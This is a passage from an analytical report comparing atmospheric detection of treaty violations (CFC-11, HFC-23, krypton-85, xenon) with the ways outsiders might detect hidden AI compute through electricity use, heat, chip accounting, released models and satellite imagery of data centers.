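The discovery probably made emissions fall sooner than they otherwise would have, and may well have caused most of the fall in 2019. This conclusion relies heavily on timing, because nobody can observe what producers would have done without the 2018 paper.

### The delay to the ozone layer

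Chipperfield and colleagues estimate the harm by running atmospheric models with different amounts of extra CFC-11. The usual benchmark is the date when ozone returns to its 1980 level. For each additional 1,000 Gg emitted, that date moves back by about 3 years for the world as a whole and 4 to 7 years for the Antarctic ozone hole. The excess emissions of 2012–2019 came to between 120 and 440 Gg, so the delays are

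- worldwide: 0.12 × 3 to 0.44 × 3, or about 0.4 to 1.3 years
- Antarctica: 0.12 × 4 to 0.44 × 7, or about 0.5 to 3.1 years

The loss of ozone at any one time is small, at most 0.1 percent of the global total and 1 percent over Antarctica in September. The loss would have been much larger if the emissions had continued. A 2018 assessment, made before anyone knew that emissions would fall, calculated that if they stayed at 67 Gg a year, the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone would return to their 1980 levels about 7 years late in the middle latitudes and 20 years late near the poles.

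Leaks from the foam made with illegal CFC-11 will add to the delay. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the unreported production to cause another 60 to 200 Gg of emissions in 2020–2060. At the same rates, that would postpone recovery by a further 0.2 to 0.6 years worldwide and 0.2 to 1.4 years in Antarctica.

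## When can an outside measurement expose cheating, and when does it fail?

Atmospheric scientists exposed the hidden CFC-11 production without entering a factory, but air measurements have had very uneven results with other gases. For HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, they differed from official figures by a factor of five. However, they would probably miss a small plant secretly separating plutonium.

### What made the CFC-11 check possible

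Seven conditions held for CFC-11:

1. The violation released something into a medium that outsiders could sample. Foam makers let part of their CFC-11 escape into the air. If they had captured all of it, the air would have shown nothing.
2. The gas lasted for decades, so several years of extra emissions built up instead of vanishing between samples.
3. It spread around the world, so a dozen remote sites could measure the total before anyone knew which continent to look at.
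4. Scientists had no fluctuating natural source to subtract.
5. Scientists knew roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys it, which they needed for the mass balance, and had good reason to think the rate was steady.
6. They had decades of earlier measurements to compare with the new ones.
7. They did not need the suspect's permission, because the stations they relied on were all outside China.

An eighth condition is that lawful activity releases none of the gas, or an amount that scientists can predict. This held only in part, because nobody knew exactly how much CFC-11 was still leaking from old foam.

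### How small a violation could the network have caught?

Even with all these conditions in place, a small enough violation would disappear in the measurement error. Montzka and colleagues put that error at 1.5 to 3 Gg for a single year's global emissions (one standard deviation, written σ below). If errors in different years are independent, averaging n years divides the error by √n. The difference between a three-year mean and an earlier ten-year mean then has an error of

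σ × √(1/3 + 1/10) ≈ 0.66σ

or about 1 to 2 Gg a year. Suppose scientists claim a rise only when it reaches two standard deviations. The smallest rise they could claim is then 2 to 4 Gg a year. With only one year of data after the change, it would be 3 to 6 Gg, so waiting two more years lowers the limit by more than a third. A longer baseline would help much less. Even an infinitely long one would only reduce the error from 0.66σ to 0.58σ, because most of it comes from the three recent years.

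The table converts emissions to production by assuming that 42 percent of the gas for closed-cell foam is released promptly if it is handled carelessly, and 20 percent if it is handled carefully.

| Error assumed | Error in the rise | Smallest rise at two standard deviations | Production, if 42% escapes promptly | Production, if 20% escapes promptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent yearly errors of 1.5 Gg | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5 | 10 |
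| Independent yearly errors of 3 Gg | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9 | 20 |
| Full error in the 2018 paper | 5 | 10 | 24 | 50 |
| Error in the later analysis that corrects for winds | 7 | 14 | 33 | 70 |

*(All in Gg a year. The last two rows use the published errors, which are for slightly different periods.)*

The top two rows are too optimistic because the errors are not independent. For example, the 12 surface sites do not perfectly represent the whole lower atmosphere. By the 2018 paper's estimate, this added about 1 Gg a year to the calculated emissions for 2014–2016. Averaging three years does not remove an error that all three share. If they shared all of their error, the three-year mean would be no better than a single year's estimate, and the limit would return to 3 to 6 Gg.

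Winds raise the limit further. The 2018 paper's highest estimate is that they produced 6 or 7 Gg of the apparent rise in CFC-11 emissions. Without a correction for winds, a real violation of that size could have been mistaken for an effect of the weather. Even the actual rise of 13 Gg falls just short of the limit by the standard in the table's last row.

Reaching the limits in the table would have taken between 5 and 64 companies the size of the illegal one in Shandong. Even then, the rise would be missed half the time, because a true rise of two standard deviations is as likely to measure below the threshold as above it. For a 90 percent chance of detection, the true rise has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 16 Gg a year with the 2018 paper's full error.

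A producer who increased emissions slowly could have hidden more. Lawful emissions should fall by about 2 percent, or roughly 1 Gg, a year as the foam bank empties. A producer whose emissions grew by 1 Gg a year would have offset that decline, and after ten years would have been releasing 10 Gg a year without raising the total. Scientists could then have pointed only to the missing decline, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well they understand the bank. The 2018 paper's main estimate was flat from 2002 to 2012, and the paper did not treat the missing decline as evidence of cheating.

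### HFC-23 and the destruction that governments reported

Chemical plants produce HFC-23 as an unwanted by-product when they make HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as PTFE. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants can destroy HFC-23 by burning it. China reported destroying 45 percent of the HFC-23 from its HCFC-22 plants in 2015 and 98 percent in 2017. India ordered its producers to destroy all their HFC-23 from October 2016. The two countries made 75 percent of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017.

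In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that these measures should have cut world HFC-23 emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, to 2.4 Gg a year. But measurements from the AGAGE network implied emissions of about 15 Gg in 2017 and a record 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg in 2018.

The gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions has persisted. Since January 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries that ratify it to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) found that governments reported 2.8 Gg of emissions for 2021, while air measurements implied 15.5 ± 0.8 Gg. The difference of 12.7 Gg is about 16 times the measurement error, whereas the rise in CFC-11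 emissions was only two or three times its error.

This evidence is much stronger partly because HFC-23 lasts for about 228 years. The molecule is about half as heavy as CFC-11, so 1 ppt spread evenly through the atmosphere weighs about 12.4 Gg. In 2018, the concentration was 31.1 ppt and rising by 1.1 ppt a year. A one-box calculation gives

emissions = (1.1 × 12.4) + (31.1 × 12.4 / 228) ≈ 13.6 + 1.7 = 15.3 Gg a year

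which agrees with the published figure. Only the 1.7 Gg depends on the lifetime, so an error of 20 percent in the lifetime would change the result by less than half a gigagram. For CFC-11, the uncertainty in the lifetime moves estimated emissions by almost 50 Gg.

HFC-23 also has hardly any bank. A plant either destroys the gas or vents it, so analysts do not have to guess how much is still inside products. And they do not need to show that emissions have risen, because they are comparing emissions with the figure governments reported for the same year.

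The earlier record makes a large error in the method unlikely. Stanley and colleagues found that atmospheric estimates of HFC-23 emissions agreed well with industrial records before 2006, and again in 2009–2012, when richer countries were paying plants in developing countries to destroy the gas. AGAGE began continuous measurements of HFC-23 only in 2007, but laboratories reconstructed emissions back to 1980 by analysing stored air samples. Stored air can therefore supply a baseline for a gas that nobody was measuring at the time.

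Other known sources could account for only part of the extra HFC-23. Some escapes when factories make other fluorinated chemicals, and a little forms in the air as other industrial gases break down. Adam and colleagues added up the highest published estimates for these sources and got 4.6 Gg for 2021, which leaves 10.9 ± 0.8 Gg unexplained.

Stanley and colleagues thought that plants were destroying less HFC-23 than governments reported, that someone was secretly making HCFC-22 and venting the by-product HFC-23, or both. Exaggerated reports of destruction are much easier to believe than secret production alone, which would require an enormous hidden industry. China's reported destruction in 2017 would amount to 15.2 Gg of HFC-23, which implies that its plants generated about 15.5 Gg while making 645 Gg of HCFC-22, a ratio of 2.4 percent. At that ratio, the gap of 12.5 Gg in 2017 would take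 about 520 Gg of unreported HCFC-22, more than half of the 947 Gg that the whole world reported making that year.

The measurements are less useful for identifying who is responsible. Emissions from eastern China alone were 3.5 ± 0.5 Gg higher in 2021 than China reported for the whole country, and 4.3 ± 0.7 Gg higher in 2022. This excess accounts for about a third of the global gap. Much of the rest could have come from places the stations cannot monitor, including Russia and India. India reported no emissions from its HCFC-22 plants in 2021 and 2022.

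Exposure has not worked as well on HFC-23 as it seems to have worked on CFC-11. World emissions of HFC-23 fell by 19 ± 8 percent between 2019 and 2023 but were still several times the reported level. The rule is also vaguer than a ban, because it limits emissions only "to the extent practicable." Projects funded under the treaty interpret that phrase as emissions of no more than 0.1 percent of the HCFC-22 produced. If every plant had met that standard in 2017, the world would have emitted about 1 Gg of HFC-23 that year. But the Kigali Amendment binds only countries that have ratified it, so the global total cannot by itself prove that any particular government is in breach.

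### Feedstock leaks: a gas whose source may be legal

The treaty exempts feedstocks from its limits, so scientists can measure the gas well and still not know whether anyone has broken a rule. The old estimate that only 0.5 percent escapes came from TEAP in the 1990s and applied to well-run plants. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, April 2026) estimates that 3.6 percent escapes, and 4.3 percent for carbon tetrachloride.

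Feedstock use also grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. The study projects that if leakage continues at current rates, the ozone layer in the middle latitudes will recover in 2073 instead of 2066.

The 3.6 percent figure has two sources. Scientists first divided the emissions they inferred from the air by the production that governments reported, which gave 2 to 4 percent. This ratio would be too high if governments had left some production out, because gas from an unreported plant adds to the emissions but not to the reported total. The calculation therefore assumes that the reports are accurate, which is what a compliance check is supposed to test. A separate estimate adds losses of 2.5 percent in production, 0.5 percent in distribution and 0.6 percent when a plant converts the feedstock into its final product. This avoids the circularity, but its accuracy depends on industry data.

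The amount of production an analyst infers from atmospheric measurements depends heavily on the leakage rate. One gigagram of emissions implies 200 Gg of production at the old rate of 0.5 percent, but only 28 Gg at the new rate of 3.6 percent. An analyst using the old rate could mistake an ordinary leaky industry for a huge secret one, while an analyst using the new rate could dismiss a real violation as leakage.

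A violation as large as the CFC-11 one could easily go unnoticed in measurements of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11. TEAP estimated that the hidden producers needed 45 to 120 Gg of carbon tetrachloride a year. At a leakage rate of 4.3 percent, they would have released about 2 to 5 Gg of it a year. Reimann and colleagues attribute 21 Gg of carbon tetrachloride emissions in 2022 to old contaminated sites and unexplained sources.

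### Krypton-85 and secret plutonium

Governments were using air samples to look for secret plutonium production long before 2018. A nuclear reactor creates plutonium inside its uranium fuel, along with krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. The krypton stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel rods to extract the plutonium. The gas then usually escapes through the plant's chimney, because it reacts with almost nothing and is difficult to filter out.

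British and American intelligence agencies sampled air over the Soviet Union for krypton-85 in the 1950s, according to *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018). In the 1980s, independent scientists used the average krypton-85 concentration in the northern hemisphere to estimate Soviet plutonium production. They corrected for radioactive decay and subtracted the krypton-85 from known American production. The two countries had released nearly all of the gas, so most of the remainder was Soviet.

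That subtraction no longer works for a small producer, because lawful reprocessing has released so much krypton. Human activity has raised the amount in the air about a million-fold since the early 1950s, according to *Tracing Noble Gas Radionuclides in the Environment*. *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* (Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker, 2015) lists ten plants as active in 2010. They released an estimated 351,000 terabecquerels (TBq) that year, including 226,000 TBq from La Hague in France. One TBq is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. Extracting that much releases about 128 TBq, less than 0.04 percent of what the lawful plants released in 2010.

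Inspectors would therefore have to catch the plume before it mixed into the background. Schoeppner estimates that a plant extracting one bomb's worth of plutonium a month has a detectable plume that covers about 23,000 square kilometers on average. In a country of 10 million square kilometers, roughly the size of China or the United States, the chance that at least one of n randomly placed air samples falls inside it is

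1 − (1 − 23,000 / 10,000,000)^n

This reaches 90 percent with 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month. A plant that takes a year to extract the same amount may have a plume of only 850 square kilometers. Schoeppner estimates that, overall, an area this large would need about 50 samples a day, or about 150 to reliably detect the smallest plants.

Plumes from lawful plants also make a hidden plant harder to detect. On about 40 percent of the world's land, they raise krypton levels more than 10 percent above the background. A hidden plant in central France would make no visible difference. Schoeppner and his co-authors suggest that known plants could declare their emissions every day so that analysts could subtract them. This would help, but the outside check would again depend partly on declarations.

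Distance also makes it hard to detect cheating without the suspect's permission. Krypton-85 from North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon would rarely be detectable outside the country. If the plant was extracting a bomb's worth of plutonium every two months, instruments in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometers away, could detect the gas on perhaps 15 percent of the days when the plant released it. In the 1990s, the CIA supplied detection equipment to the Russian embassy in Pyongyang, probably to measure krypton-85.

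A determined cheat might also stop the leak. Experimental equipment has captured at least 99 percent of the krypton in a plant's exhaust, but experts do not believe any plant uses it routinely.

The method works much better at a plant that is supposed to be closed, where the lawful amount is zero. Data from the Karlsruhe plant in Germany suggest that a monitor 5 kilometers away could detect the extraction of 40 grams of plutonium a week. At that rate, extracting enough for a bomb would take about four years. Stopping all reprocessing would make detection easier everywhere, because the krypton already in the air would slowly decay. After 30 years, the plant that made one bomb's worth a month would have a detectable plume about 12 times as large as it has today.

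### Nuclear tests and short-lived xenon

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is designed to detect radioactive traces, including four forms of xenon that can leak from underground explosions. These have half-lives of hours to days, so they decay long before they can mix around the world. That would make a check on the global total unworkable, but it helps a network detect plumes, because xenon from past activity does not accumulate and hide a new release.

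Schoeppner reports that the low background makes xenon detectable thousands of kilometers away, so stations can be 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers apart. A krypton network to find hidden reprocessing in Europe might need a station every 300 kilometers, or roughly 11 to 44 times as many for the same area. The test-ban network is designed to have 80 stations that measure radioactive traces, enough to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere with 90 percent certainty. Forty stations are enough for xenon. At $1–2 million each, 80 stations would cost $80–160 million to build and $8–16 million a year to run.

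Xenon has some lawful sources, mainly medical isotope factories and clusters of nuclear power reactors, but these affect only areas downwind. Monitoring for xenon can fail because the rock around an underground test may hold the gas in. The treaty's network therefore also includes seismometers, which record the shock whether or not any gas escapes. If xenon reaches a station, it helps to show that the explosion was nuclear.

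### How the cases compare

A gas must last for decades and mix worldwide for measurements to check the global total, but detecting a plume can be enough if the background is low, as with xenon. The amount of lawful emissions explains more of the difference between the cases than persistence and mixing do. HFC-23 gives the clearest result because plants that destroyed the gas as reported would release very little. Measuring krypton-85 worked when two countries made nearly all of it, but became much less useful as lawful reprocessing grew.

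| Condition | CFC-11 | HFC-23 | Carbon tetrachloride as feedstock | Krypton-85 | Xenon from nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation leaks into a shared medium | Partly; most stays in foam | Yes | Yes, a few percent | Yes, unless the plant captures it | Not always, if the test is underground |
| Trace persists | About 50 years | About 228 years | Decades | Half-life of 10.8 years | Half-lives of hours to days |
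| Mixes worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a small plant's share is too small to see | No |
| Little or no natural source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known removal rate | Roughly | Roughly, but it matters little | Roughly | Yes, from radioactive decay | Yes, from radioactive decay |
| Long baseline | Yes | Yes, with stored air | Yes | Yes | Less important for a sudden release |
| No permission needed from the suspect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often no, because the range is short | Yes |
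| Lawful emissions small or predictable | Partly | Yes, if reports are true | No | No, except at a closed plant | Mostly |
| What outsiders can show | That emissions rose, but not exactly how much was made | That reported emissions are far too low | That leakage is high, but not whether it is all legal | That a closed plant has restarted, but rarely that a small hidden one exists | That a test of about one kiloton or more took place, if gas escapes |

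## Is there a worldwide signal of AI computing, as the air is for CFC-11?

There is no physical measurement of the world's AI computing comparable to air sampling for CFC-11. World electricity use and waste heat include those of every data center, declared or not, but even a large secret one would be too small to detect in the total. The closest equivalent is a chip balance, the number of AI chips that manufacturers have sold minus the number that someone can locate. Public estimates leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. But those estimates come mostly from company accounts, so they are closer to the treaty's national reports than to air samples.

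### A secret cluster on the electricity bill

Suppose a government secretly runs 100,000 H100s. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format widely used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that, so the cluster does about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The secret cluster would reach the lowest limit in about seven hours and the highest in about 290 days.

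Its electricity use follows from figures published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity in 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives from this an IT power of 1,472 watts per H100, including the chip's share of servers and networking, so 100,000 chips need 147 MW. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80 percent of capacity. Taking the middle of that range,

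average draw = 147 MW × 1.3 × 0.7 ≈ 130 MW

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this comes to about 1.1 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). The table compares it with the CFC-11 violation.

| Measured flow | Yearly total | Added by the violation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 emissions | 54 Gg | 13 Gg | 24% |
| Electricity used by data centers, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.1 TWh | 0.2% |
| World electricity generation | about 31,000 TWh | 1.1 TWh | 0.004% |

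The CFC-11 violation was about 100 times larger relative to its background. A government would need more than 10 million hidden H100s to raise data-center electricity use by a quarter, which is about half of all the AI computing capacity that manufacturers have sold.

Detecting one such cluster at two standard deviations would require an estimate of data-center electricity use accurate to about 0.6 TWh, or 0.1 percent. Current estimates are far less accurate, even for sites analysts have already found. The 96 AI data centers on Epoch AI's list have a combined facility capacity of 19.6 GW. They would use 103 TWh a year at 60 percent of capacity and 137 TWh at 80 percent, a difference equal to what 30 secret clusters would use.

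World electricity generation is easier to measure because power stations have meters. But the total includes electricity for air conditioning, heating and heavy industry, and a hot summer can change it by far more than 1 TWh. The total also comes largely from national statistics, so a government that hides a data center could leave out the power station that supplies it.

Looking for a change in electricity use, as scientists did with CFC-11 in the air, would not help much, because data centers' use is already growing quickly. A secret cluster would look like slightly faster growth. OpenAI alone went from 0.6 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That increase is several times the secret cluster's capacity.

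The amount of computing per unit of electricity also keeps changing. OpenAI's power capacity grew about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who converted electricity to computing at the 2023 rate would have missed almost half of the 2025 computing capacity.

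Electricity use also doesn't show what the electricity was for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW. Like data centers, these mines draw power steadily day and night. A drop in their consumption equal to 1.3 percent of that capacity would offset the secret cluster's consumption in the world total.

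### Why heat does not build up like a gas

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so the secret cluster also gives off about 130 MW of heat. No operator can avoid this, which makes heat sound like a promising thing to measure. But CFC-11 was detectable from the other side of the world because it accumulated. For anything released at a steady rate, the amount present eventually levels off at

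amount present = release per year × lifetime in years

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, so emitting an extra 13 Gg a year would eventually add 676 Gg to the atmosphere, or about 29 ppt. Heat leaves the air within weeks or months, mostly as infrared radiation to space. If it stays for a month on average, the air never holds more than a twelfth of the heat the cluster releases in a year, however long the cluster runs.

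That amount is also far too small to measure. Spread over the Earth's surface, 130 MW is about a quarter of a millionth of a watt per square meter. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, and this varies over the 11-year solar cycle by about 0.1 percent, roughly a million times the cluster's heat.

Instruments can identify CFC-11 in a flask of air by its molecular structure, but heat from a chip is identical to heat from a kettle or a sunlit road. Even perfect thermometers therefore could not measure the world's AI computing. Heat can reveal a data center only while it is still concentrated around the building, so it can be used to examine a site but not to estimate a global total.

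Burning gas to power the cluster would release carbon dioxide, which lasts in the air and spreads around the world. But it would look the same as carbon dioxide from any other gas-fired power station, and a cluster that ran on nuclear power or hydropower would release almost none.

### Chips made minus chips located

Chips meet several of the conditions that heat and electricity fail. They last for years, they have no natural source, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. This suggests a calculation much like the mass balance for CFC-11:

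unlocated chips = chips made − chips retired − chips located

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million.

| | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

They think that much of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for." They describe all these figures as numbers of chips, but the total appears to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI gives the world's stock as about 20 million in that unit.

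Koopmanschap and Barten treat the unaccounted million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too low if the violator is a government, because it could also use chips that belong to a known company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks which companies own the chips but not where the chips are, which is covered by a separate database of sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the site database covers 15 percent of the total. This figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI had mapped 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide by then. Those sites would make up 12 percent of a total of 20.2 million. By September 2026 the database included 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it has since grown to 96 sites.

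Most of the other 56 percent is probably in ordinary data centers that a small research group has not yet mapped, but the balance cannot distinguish these from secret data centers.

### An account book instead of an instrument

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses companies' earnings reports, average prices, analysts' estimates and media reports to estimate how many chips exist. For Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI computing capacity, the main input is revenue. Epoch AI then estimates how many chips each owner has. Nvidia has said that about half of its data-center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and analysts have estimated each one's share, such as 21 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Meta in 2024. Large customers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less per chip, so Epoch AI raises its estimates of their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent.

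Most of the "located" side of the balance is therefore a share of the "made" side. If a manufacturer secretly supplied 100,000 chips and left them out of its accounts, neither side would change, and nor would the remainder. But unreported CFC-11 still added to the concentration in the air. A chip balance based on sales can reveal chips that somebody recorded and then lost track of, but not chips that nobody recorded.

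The accounts are still better evidence than a government's declaration about itself. Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors and has no commercial reason to hide sales. Some of the estimates also pass independent tests. Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's chips implies rental revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chips from the capacity of the company's data centers, which it works out partly from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think no secret factory could make frontier AI chips today, so a violator would more likely divert chips from a known factory or customer.

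The margin of error is a bigger problem. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. The world total may be more accurate than that, but an error of only 5 percent would be a million H100-equivalents. If the figures for chips sold and chips traced each have an independent error of 5 percent, the error in the difference is

√(1.01² + 0.79²) ≈ 1.3 million

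which is more than the million left unaccounted for. Exposing a single cluster of 100,000 at two standard deviations would require an error of no more than 50,000, or about 0.25 percent of the total. By this measure the chip balance needs to be almost as accurate as the electricity estimate.

Ordinary corrections to Epoch AI's estimates have been much larger. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data. A month earlier, it had cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data. In January it had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips by 36 percent, mainly because it revised which models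 Google had bought. Its estimate of the number of chips rose by only about 5 percent.

Epoch AI's total also omits the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. It doesn't include Nvidia's unsold inventory either, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Delivered chips can take weeks or months to start running, so some of the unlocated chips are in warehouses or on their way to a data center.

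Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips either, because it expects them to make little difference to such a fast-growing stock. An agreement would have to subtract them. If owners could scrap 5 percent of the world's chips in a year without proof, a cheat could keep up to a million H100-equivalents in secret by reporting them as scrapped.

### What smuggled chips show about the balance

Chip smuggling is a real test. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock, enough for more than six clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

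This trade did not show up in the world balance. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they were already counted in the sales total as ordinary purchases. The evidence came from indictments and from journalists who interviewed sellers, much as EIA had learned about CFC-11 by posing as a buyer.

Like the estimates of CFC-11 production, Epoch AI's estimate of total chip smuggling depends on a fraction that nobody has measured, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Known allegations of diversion cover about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If that is 80 percent of smuggling, the total is 350,000, but if it is 10 percent, the total is 2.8 million. Epoch AI also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and its estimate from these cases is 530,000. As a cross-check, it made a separate estimate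 from the number of Chinese resellers and the size of their sales. This gave about 700,000, with an even wider uncertainty interval.

A chip balance seems to work better for one company than for the world. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, too large to be explained by small counting errors. It does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI treats the case as an allegation. But this check compared a physical count of the equipment with a separate record of shipments, which the world balance does not do.

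Nvidia needed access to Megaspeed's data centers to make that count, whereas atmospheric scientists needed nothing from China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept the need for access but would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centers. Inspectors would count the chips already installed, then use cameras or security features built into new chips to keep chips under monitoring.

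Chips sold before such a system began would be like the CFC-11 in old foam, a large legal stock of uncertain size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to find hidden ones only once, at the start. Older chips have quickly become a smaller share of the total because sales have grown so fast. Nvidia delivered almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. But an agreement that capped chip production would slow this decline, so any chips missed in the first count would remain a significant share of the total for longer.

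### What a released model can reveal

A powerful new model is evidence of the training that produced it, and once it is released, outsiders can test it without visiting a data center. If its abilities are far beyond what a permitted training run could produce, the developer would need to explain how it was trained. Such testing is a direct form of outcome-based verification, because many of the proposed agreements are meant to prevent dangerous capabilities.

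But capabilities are a poor measure of how much computing someone used. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement falls by two-thirds in a year, a developer can use 10^25 FLOP to get the same test results that took 3 × 10^25 a year earlier. A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, so that the small model's abilities reflect computing that someone else did. An investigator who relied on test scores could therefore accuse a developer who had stayed within the limit.

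Test scores also don't add up across developers as emissions do. Ten secret training runs that produce equally capable models raise the world's best score no more than one run does. A released model also accounts for only part of its developer's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A tester with only the finished model cannot measure the computing used in those experiments.

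The main weakness is that a developer doesn't have to release a model. Foam makers could hardly use CFC-11 without letting some of it escape, but a government can train a model and keep it on its own computers. It could also release a weaker version and keep the stronger one. If it used the secret model for cyberattacks or weapons research, the results might eventually attract attention, but investigators would have to rule out human experts and lawful models as the cause. If the government only stored the model or used it for internal analysis, outsiders would have nothing to test.

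## Can satellite images, heat and grid records find a hidden AI data center?

Outsiders can't measure a worldwide total for AI computing, so they have to look for the buildings. Satellite images can usually show an AI data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has disguised it, and analysts can estimate its power capacity to within a factor of two. But almost all the public evidence comes from sites already known from companies, journalists or planning records. Finding a site in a large country without such a lead is much harder, and published tests provide little evidence of how well it would work.

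### What shows from above

The heat from a data center's chips has to leave the building, and Epoch AI considers the cooling equipment a key reason outsiders can find large sites. Cooling towers, which usually get rid of heat by evaporating water, look like rectangular blocks with large round fans on top when seen from above. Air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines, have rows of smaller fans.

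Analysts at Epoch AI also look for backup generators, usually a row of diesel units beside the building, and for a substation, which connects the site to the grid. A warehouse can have the same flat, pale roof as a data center, but it has trucks and loading bays around it instead of this equipment.

These signs vary from place to place. In hot, dry countries, operators may put substations indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained image analyst. Some sites draw their power from a distant power station, so no large generators stand nearby. Amazon's standard cloud building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious fans outside, so it lacks the most useful sign even though Amazon is not hiding anything.

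The pictures also have to be sharp. Most of these features show up when each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, but the small fans on a chiller are visible only with pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, so a building of 2,000 square meters, which could hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, fills only 20 of them. That is enough to show that someone has cleared land or put up a roof, but not what the building is for.

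Observers have many chances to look at a data center while it is being built. Among the sites Epoch AI had studied by November 2025, builders took or expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a capacity of 1 GW. Images taken before the roof goes on may show foundations that indicate where the computer racks will stand. Observers can therefore search archived images for details nobody was looking for at the time, much as scientists used stored air to establish a baseline for HFC-23.

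### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Its analysts identify the type of cooler, count the units, and measure the fans and the floor space. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas turn this into power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

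facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the coolers also remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

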